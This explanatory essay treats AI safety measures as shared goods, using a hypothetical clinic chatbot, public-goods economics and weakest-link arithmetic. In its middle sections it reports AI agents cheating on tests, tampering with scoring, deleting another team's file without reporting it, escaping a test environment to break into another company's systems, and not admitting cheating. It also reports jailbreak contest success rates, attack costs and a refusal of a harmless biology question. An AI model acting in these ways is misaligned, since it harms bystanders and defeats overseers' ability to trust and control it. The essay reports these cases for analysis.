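# Safety measures for AI models as shared goods, and what deployers owe to them

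## What are the shared safety measures, and who has to carry them out?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not make the model they use. The provider is the company that trains the model and makes it available to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, sell access to general-purpose models, which can write, answer questions and operate software in many fields. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or software firm, that uses the model in its own product or work. The end user is the person who uses that product.

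Safety work on such a product falls to both companies. The provider trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, while the deployer decides what the product may do and who monitors it. Each depends on the other's work, and often on the work of other deployers. If one customer reports a fault and the provider repairs it, the other customers get the repair too. Economists have long studied situations like this, in which people have little reason to contribute to a benefit they will receive anyway. It also raises the legal and ethical question of what a deployer owes for protection that others supply.

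### A clinic's appointment assistant

A hypothetical small clinic wants to let patients book appointments by chat. Real health systems face this decision now. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, believes that patients' own AI agents are coming and that health systems must either block them or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). Two months before that report, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records, according to Broderick (2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

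The clinic buys access to a commercial model that runs on the provider's computers. A staff member writes a page of standing instructions, called a system prompt, and connects the model to the calendar and the patient records. When a patient types that her knee hurts and she wants an appointment this week, the clinic's software sends her message to the provider along with the standing instructions and the free slots, then shows her the answer.

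The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and where the model tends to fail. It does not know that half the clinic's patients are over seventy, or that only one nurse is on duty after five, and it could not plan for every such setting. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the maker of a system for a single task usually knows its final use, whereas many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee. They also doubt that a provider's own tests reveal much about a particular product, because results change with the instructions and adaptations around the model.

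The clinic cannot inspect the model's training, but it knows its patients and staff. It can rewrite the model's standing instructions, cut off its access to the records, or put a receptionist between the model and the calendar. The patient sees a chat window and controls little beyond what she types into it.

When the parties' instructions conflict, the higher-ranked party's instructions take priority. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes this ranking as a "prompt stack". The provider's baseline rules are at the top, where neither deployer nor end user can override them. The deployer's instructions come next, and the end user's preferences come last. But a model may not follow even a high-ranking instruction. The paper's review of 287 papers on such instructions found contradictory claims about what the instructions can achieve, including evidence that some models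 stay unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety directives. If the clinic writes "never give medical advice", that instruction outranks the end user's preferences, but the clinic still has to check whether the model follows it.

Many chains are longer than this one. A software firm may adapt the model and sell the result to the clinic, which makes both the firm and the clinic deployers. Some deployers also fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further on their own data, which makes them downstream developers. The provider then supplies the base model and the computing power, and the downstream firm supplies the data and the knowledge of its field. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) calls this division of labour mutually dependent. EU law divides the chain differently, into model providers, system providers and deployers.

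Each party can usually see only as far as the companies it has contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons why a firm may not learn of a risk it needs to know about. Companies keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A company may also not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way two companies' components interact and go unnoticed until somebody uses the product. Reed and colleagues conclude that no party has a complete picture, so responsibility should depend on what each one contributed, knew and could have prevented. On that view, the clinic would not be responsible for the training data, nor the provider for the nurse's rota.

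### Who does what, and what happens when someone doesn't

Suppose a stranger opens the clinic's chat window and asks for a text message that appears to come from the clinic and persuades patients to send their insurance numbers. The model refuses because the provider trained it to. That training is a safety measure for misuse resistance, the degree to which a model and the service around it withhold help from people who intend harm. The clinic can add its own filters, but only the provider can build the refusal into the model.

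Safe deployment means using a model with checks, limits and human oversight suited to the setting, and the clinic carries out most of these measures. In its standing instructions, the clinic tells the model to pass any patient who mentions an urgent symptom straight to the nurse. A provider could not write that rule because it does not know whether the clinic has a nurse.

Incident detection means noticing, recording and passing on harmful or near-harmful events. The clinic keeps a log of conversations, a receptionist reads a sample every Friday, and the clinic reports anything that looks like a fault in the model to the provider, where someone has to read the report and act on it. Reed and colleagues studied four regulatory systems, including UK financial regulation and the EU's AI Act, and found that all four govern technology in a similar way: they identify risks, put safeguards in place,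 monitor for failure, then correct what failed. The receptionist's Friday reading is the monitoring step, and the provider has to correct any fault inside the model.

The clinic and its provider thus have a shared safety plan, a set of safety measures that works only if provider and deployers each do their part. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says more generally that reducing risk depends on measures that rely on one another and on knowledge reaching the right party in time.

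One lapse by either party is enough to defeat the other's work. Suppose the clinic never set up an identity check. A man types that he is asking for his wife, who has forgotten when her appointment is. In fact she has left him and does not want to be found. Nothing in his request would trigger a refusal, so the assistant opens her record and gives him the day and time. This puts the patient in danger even though the provider's safeguards are intact.

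The provider can also cause a failure. Suppose the clinic tests its handover rule and finds that it works, but the provider later replaces the model with a newer version without telling anyone. A patient writes that his chest has been tight since breakfast. The new version treats this as a routine complaint, so the assistant offers him an appointment on Thursday instead of alerting the nurse. The clinic tested carefully, but it tested the old version. Deployers can reduce this risk by retesting their own products after each change, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a framework for such tests, warns that they complement the provider's tests and cannot replace them.

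Harm can also arise when everyone does their job. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model from another source writes a therapeutic reply. Each component performs its function, yet a moment of stress leads to a formal report to the employer. The case is a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a shared plan needs components that work together as well as parties that do their jobs. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reaches a compatible view by a different argument, concluding that safeguards inside the model are necessary but not sufficient.

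### Private, club, common-pool and public goods

What deployers can fairly be asked to contribute depends partly on what kind of good these measures are. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson gave the classic definition of a collective consumption good, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, as one that each person can consume without reducing anyone else's consumption. Economists now call this property non-rivalry. A symphony is non-rival, but rice is rival because two people cannot eat the same grain. A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed a different test, whether anyone can keep others from using the good. A landowner can keep people out of a field by fencing it, but a household that pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from using its light.

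In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) relied on exclusion alone, treating a good as public for a group if nobody can feasibly withhold it from the other members once any member consumes it. The modern textbook definition requires a public good to be both non-excludable and non-rival, and sorting goods by these two properties gives four kinds. According to Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, Samuelson had only private and public goods, James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977.

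| | Rival: one person's use leaves less for others | Non-rival: one person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | *Private good:* food, clothing; an appointment slot at the clinic | *Club good:* a cinema screening; the provider's technical manual behind a customer login |
| **Non-excludable** | *Common-pool good:* fish stocks; the clinic's public phone line on a Monday morning | *Public good:* national defence; a medical finding, once published |

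Ostrom treated both properties as matters of degree, and technology can move a good from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. A provider that sells access by account can similarly shut out customers, so a protection inside its service is not a public good merely because many customers share it.

Olson also pointed out that whether a good is public depends on the group. A parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. He added that a public good for one group can harm another, as when a tariff helps an industry but costs its customers money. Anyone who calls an AI safety measure a public good therefore has to say which group it is a public good for.

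Externalities also help explain why shared goods run short. An externality is an effect of a transaction on someone who took no part in it. Factory smoke is a negative externality. A beekeeper creates a positive one when the bees pollinate the orchard next door. When the clinic saves money by leaving out the identity check, it puts the woman in hiding at greater risk, though she may never have opened the chat window. When the clinic's report leads the provider to repair a fault, a dentist in another city benefits without doing anything.

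Free riding means enjoying a good that others pay for while contributing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150. Each values the station at 100, so their combined value of 200 makes it worth building. If they split the bill, each gains 25 (100 − 75). If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Bob therefore does better by not paying, whether Sally pays (100 against 25) or doesn't (0 against −50). The same is true for Sally, so the station is never built, although both want it.

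So people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it together. Olson argued that even when rational, self-interested members of a large group agree on a goal, they will not act for the group's benefit unless something forces them or rewards them separately. Small groups sometimes do, though they usually stop short of the best level. Contributors also can't easily punish free riders. In an ordinary exchange, one side can walk away if the other tries to free ride, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that contributors to a shared good would hurt themselves by withdrawing. Deployers are closer to Olson's large group, since there are a great many of them and only a handful of leading providers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, see the same danger for AI safety as a whole, because everyone shares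 the benefits but those who do the work bear the costs.

### Benefit, duty and grounds

Three questions about a safety measure need separate answers: whether it benefits everyone who has to bear it, whether deployers must comply with it, and why they must. People often combine these questions when they argue that deployers must carry out an AI safety measure because it protects everyone. The first question is factual, and answering it requires counting the burdens and gains for each group. The second is about whether an obligation exists, and the third is about its source, which might be a statute, a contract or a principle of fairness.

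Who benefits from a safety measure and who has to carry it out are separate questions. A clinic in the next town benefits from this clinic's fault reports, but that alone does not oblige it to keep logs of its own. Or suppose the provider's contract requires a notice at the top of every chat that the patient is talking to a machine. If this clinic's patients all know that already, the notice does nothing for them, but the clinic has still agreed to show it.

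How a duty can end also depends on its source. The provider can release the clinic from a term of their contract, but not from a statute. A duty of fairness rests on the benefits the clinic receives from other people's efforts, so it would weaken if the clinic could show that a shared measure burdens it more than it helps, though the contract would still bind the clinic.

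## Do safe deployment and misuse resistance protect everyone?

Some AI safety measures benefit everyone, whoever pays for them, which is what people usually mean when they call AI safety a public good. But the clinic's rule that sends urgent symptoms to the nurse helps only people who use the clinic's chat, and one model's refusal does little good if another model will answer the same request. Who benefits from a safety measure depends on whom it affects and on how one company's work combines with that of others.

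### The claim and its caveats

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) made an early version of the claim in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They proposed a national "data trust" to control the data that companies use to train commercial models. One of its smaller tasks would be to pay for data that makes models safer. They counted a system as safe if people can steer it and it inhibits clear misuse, such as political violence. They argued that safety in this sense is both non-excludable and non-rival.

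Chan and colleagues therefore expected developers to free ride. Safety data, such as human ratings of which answers are harmless, cost a lot to collect, and a developer that takes the time to collect them may lose customers to one that doesn't. They admitted that this depends on how customers react to unsafe products, which they thought needed more study. They found it plausible that people would keep using a product that had enabled misuse because it was still useful.

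The argument conflates safe operation with the data that help produce it. Safe operation does protect bystanders who never paid for it, but a company can keep the data on its own servers, so the proposal needed a trust to publish them.

In March 2025 Blomquist and colleagues distinguished a core good from the tools that supply it. In climate policy the core good is a stable climate, and emissions agreements are one of the tools. In the technical version of the AI case, the core good is safe and controllable AI systems, and the tools include safety tests, verification methods and emergency response systems. A company can patent a tool or keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that the owner of such a tool keeps the benefits while its failure harms everyone.

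International statements differ on what the core shared good is. As Blomquist and colleagues read them, the statement from a 2024 meeting of AI scientists in Venice treats it as safety protocols and verification, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same month treats it as scientific knowledge about AI. The difference matters for deployers because knowledge can be supplied by publishing it, but safe systems also require someone to apply it. For example, a published guide to identity checks doesn't protect a clinic's patients until the clinic installs the checks.

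Blomquist and colleagues attach two caveats to the public-good label that matter for providers and deployers. The first is that safety work and capability work are often entangled. A better way of seeing how a model reaches its answers could improve supervision, but it could also help someone build a more powerful and riskier application. Companies and states may therefore withhold safety advances that would help everyone, and some may present ordinary capability research as safety work. Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools, incident procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms among the safety work that can be cleanly separated from capability work. Most of what a deployer does belongs on that list; the clinic, for example, could publish its handover rule without teaching anyone to build a stronger model.

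Their other caveat is that calling AI safety everyone's concern could weaken the pressure on leading developers and powerful states, which have the most control over it. The same could happen within a supply chain. The clinic benefits from the provider's refusal training but cannot improve it, so a provider that answered a complaint about weak refusals by citing shared responsibility would be asking the clinic for something it cannot do. Blomquist and colleagues favour starting with local and national measures, partly because they make it clearer who must act. Nuclear and aviation safety developed this way, with international standards following national ones. They also worry about what safety requirements would cost developing countries.

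### Sum, minimum and maximum

Even when a measure benefits everyone, an extra contribution to it can be worth a great deal or nothing. Suppose three companies put 7, 4 and 1 units of effort into a shared safety measure. Their efforts might combine in any of three common ways.

- **Sum.** Everyone's effort counts, so the total is 12. Two more units add two, whoever supplies them.
- **Minimum, or weakest link.** The smallest contribution sets the level, which is 1. Two more units from the company contributing least raise it to 3, while two more from either of the others leave it at 1.
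- **Maximum, or best shot.** The largest contribution sets the level, which is 7. Only the leading company can raise it by adding two units.

Blomquist and colleagues find examples of all three in AI safety. Joint work on safety assessment standards is a sum, which they compare to the regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, where both producing and consuming countries had to take part. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, like disease surveillance, where an outbreak that starts in one unwatched place can cross borders. A breakthrough in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, would be a best shot, because once one group had found the method, everyone could use it.

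A safeguard can depend on its contributors in different ways at different stages. Only one laboratory needs to invent a better way of training models to refuse dangerous requests. Adopting that method is a weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a crime needs only one capable model without it. Fault reports from deployers roughly add up, since each may reveal something the others missed.

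The rule also changes the effect of free riding. If one clinic sends no fault reports, reports from other clinics can partly make up for it. With a weakest-link good, other companies can't compensate for the smallest contribution, so one company's neglect can waste the others' efforts.

### Whom safe deployment reaches

The clinic's handover rule protects patients who use the chat. It works as well for the thousandth patient as for the first, and the clinic can exclude others by requiring a login, so the rule is a club good. But if a dozen patients report chest pain within an hour, they compete for the nurse's attention, and each one's protection depends on how many others need her.

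The identity check protects more people, because it covers every patient whose record the assistant can open, including the woman in hiding, who may never have used the chat. But these people are all still the clinic's patients. Suppose the clinic also lets its assistant send text messages, but only to phone numbers on file. This restriction protects strangers from messages sent by mistake or by someone who has taken control of the assistant. It is a public good for them, because they pay nothing for the protection and the clinic cannot limit it to people who do.

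As AI products do more outside the chat window, a larger share of safe deployment protects third parties. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task in many steps. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The other team had given the agent no instructions and had no chance to stop it.

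Something similar has happened outside a test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

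Ordinary business incentives discourage some of these harms more than others. A clinic that leaves out the handover rule puts its own patients at risk, and they can complain, sue or go elsewhere. Strangers who receive fraudulent texts from the clinic's assistant are not its customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Economic theory would therefore predict that deployers do too little about risks to outsiders. It gives less reason to expect them to neglect measures that patients can see and value, although patients will rarely know whether a handover rule exists until they need it.

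### Does safety belong to the model or to its use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, objected to the idea that a provider can make a model safe for everyone. They argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A provider could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, which would also block much legitimate work.

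Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about disinformation. Even if a model never wrote a false sentence, someone could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context. They concluded that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. Defences against phishing, for example, include email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They made a few exceptions for content that is wrong however it is used, above all AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they still saw some value in training models to refuse.

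If this objection is entirely right, the model's refusals do little to protect the public, and most of the protection has to come from deployers, email services and others who can see the context. The objection is right about the clinic, where a man asks for his wife's appointment time. Only an identity check can establish whether she wants him to have it, however well the model is trained.

The argument works less well when the request itself reveals the purpose. Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side don't help anyone choose. Events have strengthened that reply. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor described AI that could automate a whole cyberattack as a possibility testers should watch for. In December 2026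 the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reported that both models, working on their own with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. Withholding a model's help matters more when the model can carry out an entire attack than when it could only write one email. A model doing the whole job also receives much more of the context that was missing from the phishing example, though a hired security tester and a criminal may still ask for the same thing.

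*The Conscience Fallacy* restates the objection using engineering definitions. A security mechanism enforces a policy its owner wrote. Safety means that society will tolerate the risk from the whole system, including its users. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but a society's safety from guns also depends on laws, training and how owners behave. On this account, a provider's safeguards are security mechanisms, which can reduce risk without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The essay leaves open how well these safeguards work in practice.

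Having many deployers rely on one model also carries a risk. Engineers call it common-mode failure when identical components fail together because they share a defect. A systematic flaw in a model reaches every product built on it unless something downstream catches the error. The clinic automatically gets the provider's mistakes along with its repairs. The clinic's own checks are valuable partly because they are unlikely to share the model's defects.

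The choice of model still matters. Gray Swan runs the same tests on many models, so its figures show how much models differ on the same tasks. The cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and runs each variant five times, according to Faisal. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A deployer that chose Gemini 3.8 Flash over GPT-6.2 Astra would face cheating nearly eighty times as often on these tasks.

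Models from one company can differ widely, so choosing a provider with a good reputation isn't enough. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also measures how often attackers' attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeed. The rates were 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% with GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon.

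A deployer still has to check its own product, even if the model it uses ranks well. The clinic's booking task is not among the 25 scenarios, so the 0.8% figure does not estimate how often the clinic's assistant will misbehave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in other tests, the AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

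### The weakest service sets the level of misuse resistance

Misuse resistance mostly protects people who are not customers of anyone in the supply chain. When a model refuses to write a fraudulent message in the clinic's name, the people who would have received the message benefit. The provider cannot charge them for this protection or withhold it from those who don't pay. So misuse resistance has the features of a public good if the refusal prevents the harm, which depends on what the person who requested the message does next.

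The following example uses invented figures. Three models are available to the public. Each has a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it refuses, and a capability, meaning how much its help could contribute to harm compared with the most capable model. The exposure from one model is the share of harmful requests it answers multiplied by its capability:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × capability

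A person who intends harm can choose among the models, so the public's exposure is the largest of the three values.

| | Refusal rate | Capability | Exposure | Exposure if C refuses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| **Public's exposure** | | | **0.18** | **0.045** |

Model C is the least capable of the three, yet it determines the public's exposure, which is 0.18. If its provider raises the refusal rate from 0.40 to 0.90, the public's exposure falls by three quarters to 0.045, the value for Model B. If Model A's provider instead raises its refusal rate to 1, the public's exposure stays at 0.18. This is the weakest-link rule in another form, because if each model's protection is 1 minus its exposure, the public's protection equals the lowest of the three.

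Improving the weakest model also stops helping once its exposure falls to that of the next weakest. Model C's exposure matches Model B's when C refuses 85% of harmful requests (0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045), so raising C's refusal rate to 90% achieves nothing until B improves as well. The weakest link also depends on capability, so it isn't always the model that refuses least. If Model C had a capability of only 0.05, its exposure would be 0.03 even at a refusal rate of 40%, and Model B would be the weakest link.

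In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attempts to get past them, but getting past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The announcement's subtitle describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model". That is true for attackers who are willing to use any of the four, but the two models whose safeguards held up still stop attackers who can use only one of those two, or who give up after a refusal.

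The table gives each model a single refusal rate, but the rate also depends on the service around the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one model under several safeguard arrangements, only some of which included classifiers, separate programs that screen biological requests and answers. Every version with the full production safeguards refused the requests in one test of dangerous biology. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off.

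Comparing services is therefore more accurate than comparing models, and a deployer can build a service that is easy to misuse from a model that resists misuse. Suppose a provider loosens safeguards for a research company's verified staff, and the company shares its login with a contractor who passes it on. A stranger can now use the model with the looser safeguards, however well the provider protects its public service.

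Refusal rates can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month, using 542 biology prompts that ranged from harmless to extremely dangerous. Most results stayed level, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. Tracking harmless prompts matters because a model could get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. For the same reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

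A high refusal rate protects less than it appears to, because attackers can keep trying. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models. About 2.8% of the attempts, or 157,308, succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, a thousand attempts would produce three breaks on average. Skill also mattered, since only 1,179 of the participants succeeded even once.

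Measuring the danger by the largest single exposure may understate it. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that a strong, safeguarded model and a weaker, unguarded one could together give more harmful help than the weaker model alone.

### Displacement and open weights

In the example, improving Model A achieves nothing because everyone who intends harm looks for the easiest model to misuse. Criminologists call a similar effect displacement, as when a burglar who finds one door locked tries another. The value of Model A's safeguards depends on how common this behavior is.

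Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the people who intend harm use only Model A, while the other half choose whichever model is easiest. Model A's provider raises its refusal rate from 0.95 to 0.99. Exposure falls from 0.05 to 0.01 for the people who use only Model A, but stays at 0.18 for the others, who use Model C either way. Average exposure falls from 0.115 to 0.095. This improvement is still worthwhile, though it is half as large as it would be if nobody switched.

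Switching to another model can be very easy. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher tired of having ordinary biology questions refused compared how different models answered one. A colleague, a molecular biologist, wrote the question, which was about a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, but the other models answered, including four open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the provider. The colleague gave two of the open-weight answers 85% and Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. The models took between 3 and 27 minutes, and the comparison cost $4.59.

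In this case the refusal did not protect the public, and it inconvenienced a legitimate user, who quickly and cheaply got a good answer elsewhere. The case is weaker evidence about people who intend harm, because they may give up sooner than a determined researcher or may try harder. An open-weight model that answers a harmless question might also still refuse a dangerous one.

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested that in December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models running as agents without internet access. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4%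 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

Repeating a request made the models more likely to comply at least once. When Arena counted all five tries at each request, the average success rate rose from 15% to 28.8%, and the rate for M3.1 Flash rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If each try had an independent 44.2% chance of success, about 95% of requests would have succeeded within five tries. So M3.1 Flash must refuse some requests much more consistently than others, and a single average doesn't show which ones. The models complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after using a tool once, which would be too late if that first action were the harmful one.

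These results show that open-weight models differ in how permissive they are. They do not show whether open-weight models refuse less than closed ones, because Arena tested no closed models. Gray Swan's cheating test found no clear split between the two groups. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the two models with the highest cheating rates were both closed.

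Closed and open-weight models differ more after release. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, suspend an account, or fix a weakness for all its customers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor thought monitoring was easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the provider publishes a better version, and can train it further to refuse less.

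In the example, a person with the skill to remove Model C's refusals faces a refusal rate of zero, so exposure rises from 0.18 to C's full capability of 0.3. If a provider released an open-weight model with a capability of 0.9, exposure to such people would rise to 0.9, and the providers of A and B could not lower it by changing their own models. Exposure to skilled attackers therefore depends mainly on capability for open-weight models. The refusal rate at release still matters for everyone who uses the model unmodified.

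Not every open release makes the public less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that standard, they considered the added risk from open models low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for nonconsensual sexual images. The judgement on software flaws dates from 2024, when models were far less capable. In the example, once Model C is public, a second open-weight model with the same capability and refusal rate leaves exposure at 0.18. A release adds exposure only if it exceeds the current maximum, but nobody can undo such a release.

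The public-good argument for openness uses the term "public good" differently. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open-source software, data and content that help with development goals. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems could qualify. None has yet, according to the foreword by Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University. In another foreword, officials of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring full openness of training data and model weights may create risks of misuse. A provider that publishes its weights makes the model itself available to everyone, but loses much of its ability to maintain the model's resistance to misuse.

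Since the weakest service matters most, some proposals aim to raise the minimum level of protection. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which includes only defences that other leading developers already use. It would help most if the least protected providers adopted it, while providers that already meet it would have little more to do. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse, and this could include deployers. If the clinic ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would take on monitoring that a provider would otherwise do.

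A duty on hosts would not cover a person who runs a downloaded model at home. If that person misuses the model, the public has to rely on defences at the receiving end, such as email scanners, which can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

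## Who gains from detecting and reporting incidents, and who pays?

Nobody can repair a failed safeguard until someone notices the failure. The person who notices often works for a deployer, but most of the people who would benefit from the repair are outside that organization.

### From a log entry to a warning

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant to book a blood test for Wednesday at nine. The calendar rejects the booking because another patient has just taken the slot, but the model confirms the appointment anyway. On Wednesday the nurse has no record of it. The receptionist finds the conversation in the log and sees that the calendar returned an error. She removes the patient's name from the conversation and sends it to the provider with the standing instructions and the model's version number.

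The provider's engineers replay the conversation and find that the model misreads one type of error message as a success. They fix this in the next version. Meanwhile, they warn customers to check every confirmation against the calendar, and a dentist who has never seen the fault can add that check the same afternoon. Deployers that run an open-weight model on their own servers need the warning even more, because they won't get the fix automatically.

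A report can get lost at any point on this route. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it, and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, which must fall within its scope. At the clinic, the receptionist may assume that the patient misremembered, or the software may have deleted the log. The manager may not want to tell a supplier about an embarrassing mistake. A report that does leave the clinic may stop at the provider's support desk.

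These losses multiply, so if 70% of incidents passed each of the six filters, only about 12% would reach the database (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). The 70% is invented, but the framework describes reporting biases as compounding in this way. Sudden, dramatic harm to a well-resourced English speaker is much more likely to be recorded than slow or diffuse harm to people in remote places, or a mundane failure such as a missed blood test.

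Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of AI incidents that go unreported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 recorded incidents with the risks that companies listed on US stock markets disclose in their filings. The paper lists as a limitation that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many incidents involving large, English-speaking companies. Such data can't supply a reporting rate, because that would require a count of the incidents that never reached a database.

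Companies can also overlook incidents in their own records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. A clinic that relies on a receptionist to read a sample of transcripts on Fridays can check far less.

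### What one deployer can see

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million uses, and a deployer's product handles 100,000 uses a month. The deployer should expect 0.1 cases a month. Its chance of seeing at least one in a given month is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 10%. A hundred such deployers together should expect ten cases a month.

| | One deployer | A hundred deployers together |
|---|---|---|
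| Expected cases a month | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one case in a month | about 10% | over 99.99% |
| Average wait for the first case | 10 months | 3 days |
| Average wait for the third case | 30 months | 9 days |

The third case matters because a single one proves little. In a typical month, nine or ten of the hundred deployers would see the failure, nearly all of them just once, and each might take it for a typing error or a fault in the calendar. Somebody has to compare the cases to see the common cause. A deployer working alone would wait two and a half years for its third case, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the model.

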